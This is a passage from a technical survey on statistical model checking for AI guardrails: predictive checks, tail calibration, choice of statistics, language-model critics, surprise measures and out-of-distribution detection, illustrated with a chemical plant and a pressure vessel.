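Li and Huggins tested the checks on the Poisson model used for the plant. To measure false alarms, they simulated 1,000 data sets for which the model was correct at each of five sizes, from 50 to 5,000 observations. With even splits and a weak prior, the single and divided checks both kept false alarms near the 5% threshold. To measure power, they simulated counts whose variance was wrong for a Poisson distribution, in samples of up to 50,000, and checked the mean. The single-split column below comes from the formula.

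| Real variance divided by the model's | Ordinary posterior check | Single split | Divided split, large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.001% | near 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.6% | near 100% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 4% | below 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 38% | near 100% |
| 21 | 0% | 67% | near 100% |
| 201 | 0% | 89% | near 100% |

The top rows show that a single split seldom catches a model whose predictions are too vague. Moran and colleagues found something similar with newspaper articles, where their holdout check rejected a model that sorted words into too many topics but passed models with very few.

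Splitting has other drawbacks. The posterior is based on less data, and the result depends on which observations the analyst held back. The divided check also needs a large sample and a suitable number of groups. About the square root of the sample size works, and many more groups than that produce too many false alarms. Strong priors can also cause false alarms. Li and Huggins placed the true rate at the 95th percentile of the prior and gradually increased the prior's weight. The single check raised too many false alarms once the prior carried a tenth of the total weight, and the divided check did so once it carried a hundredth.

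Nor does splitting always win. In a simulation with grouped data whose variance within groups was twice what the model assumed, the ordinary check beat every split check, because the statistic was one that the posterior could not easily adapt to. (Which statistic to choose is the subject of the next section.)

### Turning the data into uniform random numbers

Covington and Miller's *uniform parametrization check* avoids both splitting the data and fitting the model repeatedly. Most models can be written as a procedure that turns independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, into a hypothesis and then a data set. To reverse this procedure, the analyst draws one hypothesis from the posterior and works out which uniform numbers would have produced it and the real data.

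If the model is correct, the recovered numbers are exactly independent and uniform, for any amount of data. To see why, suppose we draw a hypothesis from the prior, generate data from it, and then draw a second hypothesis from the posterior given those data. By Bayes' theorem, the second hypothesis and the data have the same joint distribution as the first hypothesis and the data, so inverting the data-generating procedure with either hypothesis gives independent uniform numbers.

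At the plant, the posterior draw is almost certainly "3 a day". At that rate, a day with nine alerts corresponds to a uniform number above 0.996. Three such days in a row happen by chance about once in 18 million trials.

The analyst can use standard tests to check whether any of the recovered numbers is extreme, whether they are uniform, and whether neighbouring ones are related. In one example, Covington and Miller simulated 100 yes-or-no results, each with an 80% chance of copying the previous one, and fitted a model that assumed independence. The p-value was 74% for the uniformity test, which showed no sign of misfit, and about 5 in a million for the test of dependence between neighbours.

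A larger experiment used a time series in which each value is a fraction of the previous one, plus noise. It covered five scenarios, each with 100,000 simulated data sets of 500 values and one posterior sample per data set. When the model was correct, all six tests gave uniformly distributed p-values. When the noise grew over time, the test for dependence on time responded strongly and the others showed no serious problem. When each value also depended on the one two steps back, the test for that dependence responded most, but all the others responded too, so an alarm does not always identify the faulty part of the model.

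The method needs only one run of the sampler. A single posterior draw adds noise, so Covington and Miller combine the p-values from multiple draws. Because these draws are based on the same data, they are not independent, and the formula used to combine their p-values has a false-alarm rate that is only approximately right for thresholds below 5%. The check also tests the prior. When Covington and Miller gave the yes-or-no example a badly chosen prior, the model failed all three tests, including the two it had passed before.

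### Models that learn hidden variables

Many modern generative models produce each observation from a handful of hidden variables. Engineers often fit such a model with a simple prior for these variables, and then simulate from the distribution of hidden values that the model has inferred from real data. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, extend the holdout check to this two-stage procedure. It takes three sets of data:

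1. Fit the model on the training set.
2. Infer the hidden variables for every observation in a second set and pool them.
3. Draw hidden values from the pool, simulate observations from them, and compare these with the third set.

The proof of calibration assumes, among other conditions, that the third set is much smaller than the other two. Otherwise the check is sensitive enough to detect ordinary estimation error and report it as misfit.

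The first experiment fitted a linear model with ten features and two hidden variables to 500 simulated data sets, with 5,000, 5,000 and 1,000 observations in the three parts of each. The p-values were roughly uniform when the prior for the hidden variables was correct, and also when the real hidden values came from two clusters the prior did not allow for. Simulations from the wrong prior almost always failed. So a pass here means the whole procedure imitates the data well in the respect tested, though part of the model may still be false.

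The results were less clear for variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress data into hidden variables and reconstruct them. In 200 trials on simulated heavy-tailed data, the p-values peaked at 0 and 1. Dutta and Moran cannot tell whether the generated data were really wrong or whether training and approximation errors caused the peaks. The same ambiguity would arise for a guardrail whose sampler is a neural network.

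### Comparing two posteriors

A different approach, first circulated in December 2025, needs neither a holdout set nor a chosen statistic. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, compare the ordinary posterior with a second distribution over hypotheses, fitted so that its averaged forecast predicts the data well. Let $Q$ be any distribution over hypotheses, $Q_0$ the prior and $\mathrm{KL}$ the relative entropy. The two distributions minimise

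$$\text{ordinary:}\quad -\sum_i \int \log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$$

$$\text{predictive:}\quad -\sum_i \log\!\int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average, so the first scores each hypothesis separately and the second scores their blend. If one hypothesis is true, both distributions should concentrate on it as data accumulate. If none is true and a blend predicts better than any single hypothesis, the second distribution stays spread across several hypotheses.

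In the earlier fair-coin example, where the only hypotheses are a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, the ordinary posterior usually ends up almost certain of one of them. The predictive version instead stays near an even split between the two, because that mixture gives heads a 50% chance, which is correct.

The comparison would fail at the plant because no blend of 1, 2 and 3 alerts a day predicts nine alerts better than "3 a day" does alone. After a month of nine-alert days, both distributions would put nearly all their weight on 3 a day. The method can therefore miss a truth that lies outside the range of the listed hypotheses, although it can detect one that lies between them.

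Liu and colleagues test the difference between the two distributions by simulating many data sets from the fitted model and recomputing both distributions for each. They give conditions under which the false-alarm rate is correct in large samples, for regression models that are linear in their unknowns. The repeated fitting is practical only when simulation and inference are fast. In their main application, mapping the ground from the travel times of seismic waves, they compare the distributions by eye instead. This comparison distinguished a correct model from one with misplaced sensors.

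### What a designer can assume about false alarms

The threshold of a holdout check is roughly its false-alarm rate if the data are independent, the sample is reasonably large, the prior has little influence compared with the data, the statistic behaves like an average, and the sampler approximates the posterior accurately. This rate applies to a single check run once, and repeating the check as data arrive raises it.

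Dependence between observations breaks this guarantee because the held-out data are no longer a fresh sample. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve, but each keeps 90% of the previous reading's deviation from the long-run average. A model has the correct bell curve but wrongly treats the readings as independent. In a long record, a holdout check on the mean that fits the first half and tests the second raises an alarm about 65% of the time at a 5% threshold. If the check instead fits the odd-numbered readings and tests the even-numbered ones, it almost never raises an alarm, because each test reading closely resembles its neighbours in the fitted half. Even when the model includes the correct correlation, the odd-even split gives a p-value between 44% and 56% in 95% of data sets, so the p-values still cluster around 50%, as before.

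Li and Huggins found the same sensitivity in real data on the delays of 327,346 flights from New York in 2013. When they held back observations from throughout the year, a regression model passed with a p-value of 0.626. When they fitted the earlier part of the year and tested the later part, the p-value was 0.000. The second split is closer to a guardrail's task, because a guardrail evaluates actions that have not happened yet. Liu and colleagues point out that a suitable holdout set is hard to construct when data are strongly dependent, as their seismic measurements are.

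A guardrail's data will often be dependent, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. The harm bound allows for this, but the calibration proofs for holdout and split checks do not. The guarantee for uniform parametrization checks still holds if the hypotheses describe the dependence correctly, but it only limits the false-alarm rate averaged over the prior. If that average is $a$, the rate when hypothesis $i^*$ is true can be as high as $a/P(i^*)$. With a 1% threshold, this limit is 3% if the true hypothesis has a prior of one third, but it exceeds 100%, and so guarantees nothing, if the prior is one in a thousand.

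## Which features of the data should a check examine to catch misfit that bears on harm?

A predictive check can detect a fault only if the fault changes the check's discrepancy statistic. If that statistic is unrelated to how harm comes about, the check is no use to a guardrail, however well a designer controls its false-alarm rate.

### A pressure vessel that passes two checks and fails a third

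Suppose the chemical plant also records the highest pressure in its reactor vessel each day, and the vessel may burst above 66 bar. Over 1,000 days, the readings average 50 bar with a standard deviation of 2 bar, and the highest is 62 bar. The model assumes independent readings from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The readings actually follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation. This distribution is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails.

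With a vague prior, posterior predictive checks give these results.

| Statistic | Observed value | Chance of a value at least as high in simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 bar | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 2 bar | 50% |
| Highest reading | 62 bar | about 1 in 700,000 |

The model passes the first two checks because the posterior has adapted to those two features. (A holdout check on the standard deviation would be more likely to fail, since the spread of heavy-tailed data varies a lot from one half of the record to the other.) The highest reading lies six standard deviations above the average, which is almost impossible under the normal model. Under the t distribution, 61% of such records would contain a reading at least that high.

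The same feature determines whether the vessel bursts. Under the fitted normal model, the daily chance of exceeding 66 bar is below one in a hundred trillion, but the real chance is 0.04%, or about once in seven years.

Frazier and Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, fitting a normal forecasting rule to data from a skewed gamma distribution, with 200 data sets at each of three sizes. A check on the variance never raised an alarm. A check on the skewness, which measures asymmetry, raised one in 99% of data sets with 100 observations and in all of the larger ones. Its false-alarm rate on normal data was between 3% and 4.5%, at a threshold of 5%. The misfit mattered for forecasts of high values. The 95% intervals for the 95th percentile contained the true value in about half the trials with 100 observations, and in only 10%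 with 500.

### Mice and tigers

Any model of real data is wrong somewhere, so a designer also has to decide which faults to ignore. In *Science and Statistics* (1976), Box wrote that scientists must be alert to what is importantly wrong, and that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad".

The vessel's pressure record could contain both a harmless misfit and a dangerous one. Suppose the gauge rounds to the nearest tenth of a bar. A normal distribution gives exact repeats a probability of zero, so the model is certain to fail a check on the number of repeated readings. This misfit is harmless because rounding changes no reading by more than 0.05 bar. The heavy tail is the dangerous misfit, but it has the larger p-value here, so ranking the two by p-value would put the harmless one first.

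*Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and checking models, says there is no general way to choose checks. It recommends "severe tests", a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, meaning checks that a model will probably fail if it would mislead the analyst on the most important questions. Frazier and Wang want a statistic that stabilizes as data accumulate. They also want it to respond to errors in the quantity of interest and to be general enough to reveal problems that this quantity does not capture, two requirements that are in tension.

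### Tails

The maximum is the simplest tail statistic, but it uses only one reading. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split the question in two. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $F(t)$ the forecast probability that it is at most $t$, and $t$ a high threshold. The *occurrence* check asks whether the outcome exceeds the threshold as often as forecast, so that

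$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{1-F(t)} \approx 1$$

The *severity* check asks whether, once above the threshold, the outcome goes as far beyond it as forecast:

$$P(Y>t+x \mid Y>t) \approx \frac{1-F(t+x)}{1-F(t)}$$

The vessel's pressure exceeds a threshold of 56 bar on about 1.4 days in 1,000 under the normal model and about 7 under the true distribution. If the record contains seven such days, the posterior predictive p-value is about 0.1%. The model also gets severity wrong: once the pressure is above 56 bar, the chance that it also exceeds 58 is 2% under the model and 45% in reality. Occurrence and severity both need checking, because a forecast that halves the probability of exceeding every high level would pass a severity check while understating how often high pressure occurs.

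Checks on the overall shape of a distribution can miss such errors. A common check calculates the probability each forecast gave to a value lower than the actual outcome, then tests whether these probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster whose forecasts are always biased, randomly up or down, but who passes this check because the two biases cancel. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses tail calibration because weather forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about the intensity of extremes.

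A single score for the whole forecast has the same weakness. *AutoStan* (2026) describes a coding agent that revises a Bayesian model and keeps the change if it improves the average log probability of held-out data. This scoring rule is *proper*, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. But Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the truth from a forecast with the wrong tail, and they show that using several rules together does not help. Suppose a forecast is correct except that it makes pressures above 66 bar a hundred times too rare. Its expected log score would be only 0.0015 per day worse than the true distribution's, in natural-log units, which is too small a difference to detect in any ordinary record.

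Tail statistics miss faults in the middle of the distribution, and they rest on few data points. They also can't test the model beyond the highest reading, so they would not detect a new mechanism that takes over above 62 bar.

### Dependence and subgroups

A vessel might survive one day of high pressure but not five in a row. If days are independent, five consecutive readings above 52 bar are a one-in-10,000 event from any given starting day. They are far more common if each reading carries over most of the previous day's deviation. The average, standard deviation and maximum can still look normal, because none of them depends on the order of the readings. Residual autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's forecast error and the next day's, reveals this dependence. It can miss calm and turbulent periods, in which the size of the errors persists but their direction is unpredictable.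 To detect those periods, the analyst needs the autocorrelation of the errors' absolute values.

Subgroup statistics reveal errors that cancel in the total. Suppose the plant's alerts average 2 a day from Monday to Saturday and 9 on Sundays, when a smaller crew is on duty. The overall average is 3, so the hypothesis "3 a day" passes a check on the total. It would fail a check on the variance, but that check would not show that Sunday is the dangerous day to raise the reactor's output. *Bayesian Workflow* especially recommends checking groups that the model leaves out. This is only possible if someone recorded the grouping, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no labels define 1,024 combinations, most with too few observations to test.

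### Statistics that depend on the hypothesis

When observations have different expected values, raw data can hide misfit, so the analyst has to compare each observation with the hypothesis's prediction for it. Frazier and Wang did this with regressions predicting the CD4 immune cell counts of 2,139 patients in an HIV drug trial. A model with normal errors passed a check on the sum of squared residuals but failed one on the 99.5th percentile of the absolute residuals (p < 0.0001). A model with Student-t errors passed both. *Bayesian threshold selection for extremal models using measures of surprise* (2013) draws the same distinction between a measure of overall fit (the reciprocal of the likelihood) and a statistic aimed at particular quantiles, such as those near the maximum.

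These statistics still use the data twice, so their p-values cluster around one half like the others. In *Rejoinder* (2008), part of a debate about checking models of grouped data, one proposed method produced a p-value of 0.479 for the largest group average and 0.476 for the largest distance between a group average and the unknown overall mean.

### Statistics built from the harm itself

A count of near misses is more informative than a count of the harmful event, though less direct. A guardrail exists to prevent events that have rarely or never happened, so a count of them usually has almost no power to detect misfit. For the vessel, the harmful event is a day above 66 bar, and days above 56 bar are near misses. The record contains no days above 66 bar, and the normal model predicts none, so a check that counts them passes. The true distribution also produces none in two thirds of 1,000-day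 records.

Another approach tests the model's confidence about a chosen quantity. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, create many new data sets by sampling the real observations with replacement, compute a posterior from each, and average these posteriors. Let $v$ be the variance of the chosen quantity under the ordinary posterior and $v^*$ its variance under the average. With $N$ observations in every data set, and $N$ large,

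$$v \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad v^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ reflects the uncertainty the model implies, and $s^2$ reflects how much the estimate actually varies from sample to sample. The two are equal if the model is correct, so $v^*$ should be about twice $v$. A higher ratio of $v^*$ to $v$ means the posterior is overconfident about that quantity.

For the vessel, the quantity could be the safety margin, meaning the number of standard deviations between the average pressure and the limit. Heavy tails make the estimated standard deviation less stable. If the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, is 9 instead of the normal distribution's 3, the ratio is about five. But the method tests only the uncertainty around the model's best-fitting value. A precisely estimated margin of eight standard deviations still gives the wrong chance of a burst if the distribution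 isn't normal.

### One statistic or many?

A designer who does not know which fault to expect might run all of these checks. But if 24 independent, calibrated checks each use a 5% threshold, a correct model will fail at least one 71% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of checks, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even if the checks are not independent.

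The correction makes misfit harder to detect. The check on the vessel's highest reading would still fail easily. But in the earlier example of 0, 0 and 9 alerts in three days, the check on the largest daily count gave 0.8%, which becomes 19% when multiplied by 24, above the 5% allowance. One remedy is to divide the allowance unevenly, for example by reserving four of the five percentage points for near misses and letting the other 24 checks share the last one. The near-miss p-value of 0.1% would then raise an alarm, and the other checks could still catch a gross fault of another kind.

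Alternatively, a single statistic can compare the whole distribution of the real data with that of the simulated data. The *maximum mean discrepancy* uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a similarity score that falls as two observations move apart. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(X,X') + E\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,E\,k(X,Y)$$

With a suitable kernel, the kernel distance between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, so in principle it detects any difference. But it loses power as the number of measured variables grows. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) showed that the distance can shrink towards zero as variables are added, even when the relative entropy between the distributions stays the same.

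*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows which differences a kernel test can detect with $N$ observations of $p$ variables. If $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt p$, the test responds only to differences in the averages and the total variance. If $N$ grows more slowly than $p^{3/2}$, it responds mainly to differences in averages, variances and correlations. These are growth rates, not exact cut-offs, but as a rough guide, $p^{3/2}$ is 1,000 for a plant with 100 sensors. With fewer observations than that, a general-purpose test like this one could easily miss heavy tails that a count of near misses would catch.

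### Language models as critics

Choosing statistics takes expertise, and researchers have begun to automate it. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the critic. The critic receives a description of the data set and the code of the statistical model, but not the data or the model's predictions. It proposes statistics suited to the statistical model's assumptions and writes each as a short program. Ordinary software then computes posterior predictive p-values and applies the Bonferroni correction, so a baseless criticism should seldom pass.

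Li and colleagues tested the system by pairing simulated data with correct models and with deliberately flawed ones, such as a normal model for Student-t data. They requested 24 statistics each time. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and at every false-alarm rate the system detected more flaws than checks on the mean and variance did. Those checks are a weak baseline, as the vessel example shows, but the critic did propose kurtosis for the Student-t data without being told what was wrong. In a separate test on simulated household radon levels, the model left out which floor each measurement came from. Five of 20 criticisms were significant at 1%, and four of those identified the floor. The critic often proposed subgroup statistics, for instance comparing the spread of readings in basements and on first floors. Its main weakness came from not seeing the data or predictions.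 In one case, it missed that a model predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative.

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, June 2026) adapts the critic for a program that invents and tests psychological theories. The critic proposes eight statistics per round and passes on those significant at 5%. Without a correction, eight independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time. False alarms matter little when they only prompt another theory, but they matter more in a guardrail, which would refuse actions because of them. *VESTA* (Rudman, Divekar and colleagues, June 2026) lets a model that can interpret images write its own plots and tests. Some of its benchmark data are the masses of newborn stars, for which the competing distributions look different only when both axes are logarithmic. VESTA outperformed earlier automated systems, but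 its visual tools were no better than those written by experts.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues published detection rates for misspecified probabilistic programs of the kind language models write in *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026). They defined 20 specifications covering 14 kinds of error, each with a correct program and a faulty one that still runs, and generated ten data sets for each. Their predictive checks used the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros, and added other statistics, such as autocorrelation, for particular errors.

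| Test | Faulty programs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and a self-consistency test | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus comparison with a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search through standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

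The last row requires a correct program to compare with, which a guardrail doesn't have, so the relevant range is 62% to 78%. Different statistics caught different errors. The maximum exposed normal models of heavy-tailed data, and the number of zeros exposed count models that predicted too few zeros. Even with the correct program for comparison, the test caught only 56% of models that ignored changing volatility and 26% of models that used the wrong formula to turn inputs into probabilities or rates. The wrong-formula models often escaped because they reproduced the statistics being checked. Some models escaped because their predictions were vague enough to cover almost any data.

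A guardrail's checks may do worse than these rates suggest. The errors are textbook ones, and statisticians already know which statistic exposes most of them. The comparison with the correct program also allows a loss of up to 0.15 per observation in the held-out score. The forecast that made a burst a hundred times too rare lost a hundredth of that. Xu and colleagues call their 2% false-alarm rate a lower bound, because they excluded kinds of model for which the sampler failed even on the correct program.

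### Choosing a statistic without a suspect

A designer can choose a useful check with only a vague suspicion of what is missing, although Draper's objection that every discrepancy implies an alternative suggests that they must already suspect the missing hypothesis. To choose the near-miss count, an engineer needs to know the safety limit and to expect that pressure usually passes 56 bar more often before it ever reaches 66. The count would respond to heavy tails, a sticking valve or a cause nobody has imagined, provided that the cause had already made high readings more common. The designer works backwards from the harm to its precursors and doesn't have to explain them.

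Automated critics can search for faults the designer has not considered, but they miss others. Prystawski and colleagues warn that scientists who rely on one set of AI theorists could overlook good theories that those systems are unlikely to propose. Automated critics could overlook good test statistics in the same way, especially if one language model writes both the guardrail's hypotheses and the checks on them.

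Both approaches need a recorded variable that changes before the harm occurs. If corrosion is going to make the vessel fail, but the plant records only pressure and alerts, no statistic will give warning until the corrosion affects the pressure or the alerts.

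## What do measures of surprise detect in a single new observation?

The predictive checks so far compare a whole record with simulated ones. A guardrail also has to respond to each observation as it arrives. For this it can use a measure of surprise, which gives a single observation a number that depends on the system's current beliefs. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions used to study the brain and sorts them into four categories by what they measure: how wrong a prediction was, how strongly the observation indicates that the environment has changed, how far it conflicts with a confident belief, and how much it changes beliefs.

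### Four definitions

Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the probability of hypothesis $\theta$ before the new observation $y$, $\pi'(\theta)$ its probability afterwards, and $p(y)$ the predictive probability of $y$, averaged over $\pi$.

*Shannon surprise* measures how badly the prediction missed:

$$S_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log p(y)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An outcome that was certain scores 0, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9.

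*Bayesian surprise*, from Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, is the relative entropy between the beliefs after and before:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}} = \sum_\theta \pi'(\theta)\log\frac{\pi'(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}$$

Modirshanechi and colleagues swap $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The values then differ, but both versions are zero exactly when beliefs stay where they were.

*Bayes factor surprise* compares the original prior's prediction, $p_0(y)$, with the current one:

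$$S_{\text{BF}} = \frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}$$

A value of $S_{\text{BF}}$ above 1 suggests that the environment has changed and that the system should start learning from scratch. If the environment changes with probability $c$ at each step, the probability that it has just changed is $mS_{\text{BF}}/(1+mS_{\text{BF}})$, where $m=c/(1-c)$.

*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) introduced *confidence-corrected surprise*, the relative entropy from the current beliefs to those that someone with no prior preference would form from $y$ alone. An observation that contradicts a belief scores higher the more committed the system is to that belief.

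### When every hypothesis fails equally

Suppose every hypothesis gives an observation a probability of 0.001. The predictive probability is then also 0.001, so Shannon surprise is 6.9 nats. But the shared probability cancels in Bayes' theorem, so the posterior equals the prior and Bayesian surprise is zero.

An identity that Modirshanechi and colleagues derive for their version shows why:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}} = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\big[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\big] - \big[-\log p(y)\big]$$

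Bayesian surprise is the average Shannon surprise under the separate hypotheses, minus the Shannon surprise under their blend. A failure that all the hypotheses share adds the same amount to both terms, so it does not change the difference.

Itti and Baldi discuss this case and count the zero as an advantage. An observation that is improbable under both of two rival hypotheses doesn't help to choose between them, so they call an outlier detector's alarm a false positive. That suits their aim of predicting where people look. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips, and 72% of gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise. A guardrail, however, should raise an alarm when an observation is improbable under both hypotheses.

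At the chemical plant, the three hypotheses fail to different degrees, but Bayesian surprise still fades quickly. After three days with nine alerts each, the posterior probability of "3 a day" is 99.96%. We can compare two possible fourth days.

| Measure | No alerts | Nine alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | 3.0 nats | 5.9 nats |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.0004 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Bayes factor surprise | 3.7 | 0.36 |
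| Confidence-corrected surprise | 2.4 nats | 0.07 nats |

If alerts average 3 a day, the probability of a day with none is 5% and the probability of a day with nine is 0.27%. Only Shannon surprise ranks the nine-alert day as more surprising. The Bayes factor falls below 1 because the original prior predicts nine alerts worse than the current beliefs do. If the system allows a 1% chance of change each day, seeing nine alerts lowers the probability that a change has just happened from 1% to about 0.4%. Confidence-corrected surprise is small because a newcomer with the same three hypotheses would also choose "3 a day". These measures can detect a move from one listed hypothesis to another, but in this case none of the listed hypotheses is true.

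Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, make the related criticism that Bayesian surprise shrinks as data accumulate, because each new observation moves the posterior less. Their example is the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. A single measurement of its lifetime would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small.

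Bayesian surprise can also be large when no hypothesis is missing. If we treat the 27 alerts in three days as a single observation and add the correct rate of 9 a day to the list with a prior of one in a thousand, Bayesian surprise is 6.9 nats, because nearly all the probability moves to the new hypothesis, which explains the data well. Without that hypothesis it is only 1.1 nats, because with three equally probable hypotheses it cannot exceed $\log 3$, whatever the data. (The reversed version gives 15.3 nats with the new hypothesis and 9.4 without it.) Shannon surprise is instead lower when the correct rate is included, at 9.5 nats compared with 15.3 when it is not.

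### Improbable outcomes that are not surprising

Shannon surprise has the same weakness as the marginal likelihood, which is that a low probability proves little on its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dartboard that a dart is equally likely to hit anywhere. If the board is divided into 1,000 equal cells, every throw has a Shannon surprise of 6.9 nats, even though the model is perfect and nobody learns anything from the throw.

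So 6.9 nats could indicate a serious misfit or an ordinary throw. To tell them apart, we need the surprise that the model itself expects on average, known as its *entropy*:

$$H = \sum_y p(y)\,[-\log p(y)]$$

The dartboard's entropy is 6.9 nats, so no throw exceeds it. At 3 alerts a day the entropy is only 1.9 nats, and a day with nine alerts scores 5.9. The model expects a surprise that large on 0.4% of days. That is worth noting, but it would happen by chance more than once a year, so one such day is weak grounds for refusing an action. (Accumulating surprise over time gives stronger evidence, at the cost of new kinds of false alarm.)

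*Residual information surprise*, which Wang and colleagues also describe, uses a different baseline, the most probable outcome. It is the logarithm of the ratio that David Draper proposed as an alternative to tail probabilities, and it is zero for every throw at the dartboard. But even the most probable outcome can be a reason to doubt the model. If a coin with a 60% chance of heads is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads. Its surprise is 511 nats, about 26 standard deviations below the expected 673, because the standard deviation is only about 6.

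A guardrail should therefore also treat too little surprise as a sign of misfit. If the pressure gauge on the plant's reactor vessel sticks at 50 bar, its average reading, each reading has the highest density the normal model can give. The surprise of one such reading is 1.6 nats against an expected 2.1, which is unremarkable. But if the model treats readings as independent, the average surprise over 100 of them is seven standard deviations below the expected value.

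### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

A neural network trained to model the distribution of its inputs can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Researchers had hoped that a system could use low likelihood to recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to make predictions about them. The team trained Glow, a network that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured its average surprise in bits for each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image. New photographs from CIFAR-10 scored 3.46, while photographs of house numbers, which Glow had never seen, scored 2.39, so the unfamiliar images were less surprising by more than 3,000 bits each. Two other kinds of network behaved in the same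 way. The effect did not occur in reverse, since the animals and vehicles were more surprising to a model trained on house numbers.

An equation that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work explains how this can happen. For images from any distribution $Q$, a model $p$ has an average surprise of

$$E_Q[-\log p(y)] = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

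The first term, entropy, measures how varied the images are, and the second is the misfit that a guardrail needs to detect. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so their low entropy can outweigh a large misfit, even if the model fits its own training images well. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding faint random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. Likelihood then separated them from the training images almost perfectly.

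In response to the failure, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed comparing surprise with its expected value. A model's *typical set* contains the outcomes whose surprise is close to the entropy. In many dimensions this set can lie far from the point of highest density. If 3,072 numbers follow independent bell curves, the density is highest where all of them equal their averages, but nearly every sample lies about 55 standard deviations from that point. For a batch of $M$ images, the test raises an alarm when

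$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}-\log p(y_j) - H\right| > \epsilon$$

Nalisnick and colleagues estimated $H$ by the average surprise of the training images and set $\epsilon$ by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The test failed in other cases. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, even when each batch held 150 images. When Glow was trained on faces, its surprise at CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution as its surprise at new faces, so no threshold could separate the two. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, a 2025 paper on anomaly detection, attributes such failures to the test's design. The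 test monitors one average, so it can detect only changes that move that average, and it loses power when batches are small. That loss of power is a serious limitation for a guardrail that must judge a single observation.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a generally reliable score. *LACToS* (2026), which applies typicality to small regions of an image, still favors typicality over likelihood for whole images. For tables of measurements, however, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that unfamiliar rows rarely get a higher likelihood than familiar ones, and that the typicality test does worse overall than plain likelihood. The plant's alerts and pressure readings are closer to tables than to images. Detecting unfamiliar observations would be harder for a guardrail that watched the plant through cameras.

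*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more basic objection that improving a model's likelihood need not improve detection. In one experiment, unfamiliar inputs became steadily easier to detect as the researchers made the density model worse. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the many proposed repairs, including typicality, for reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers.

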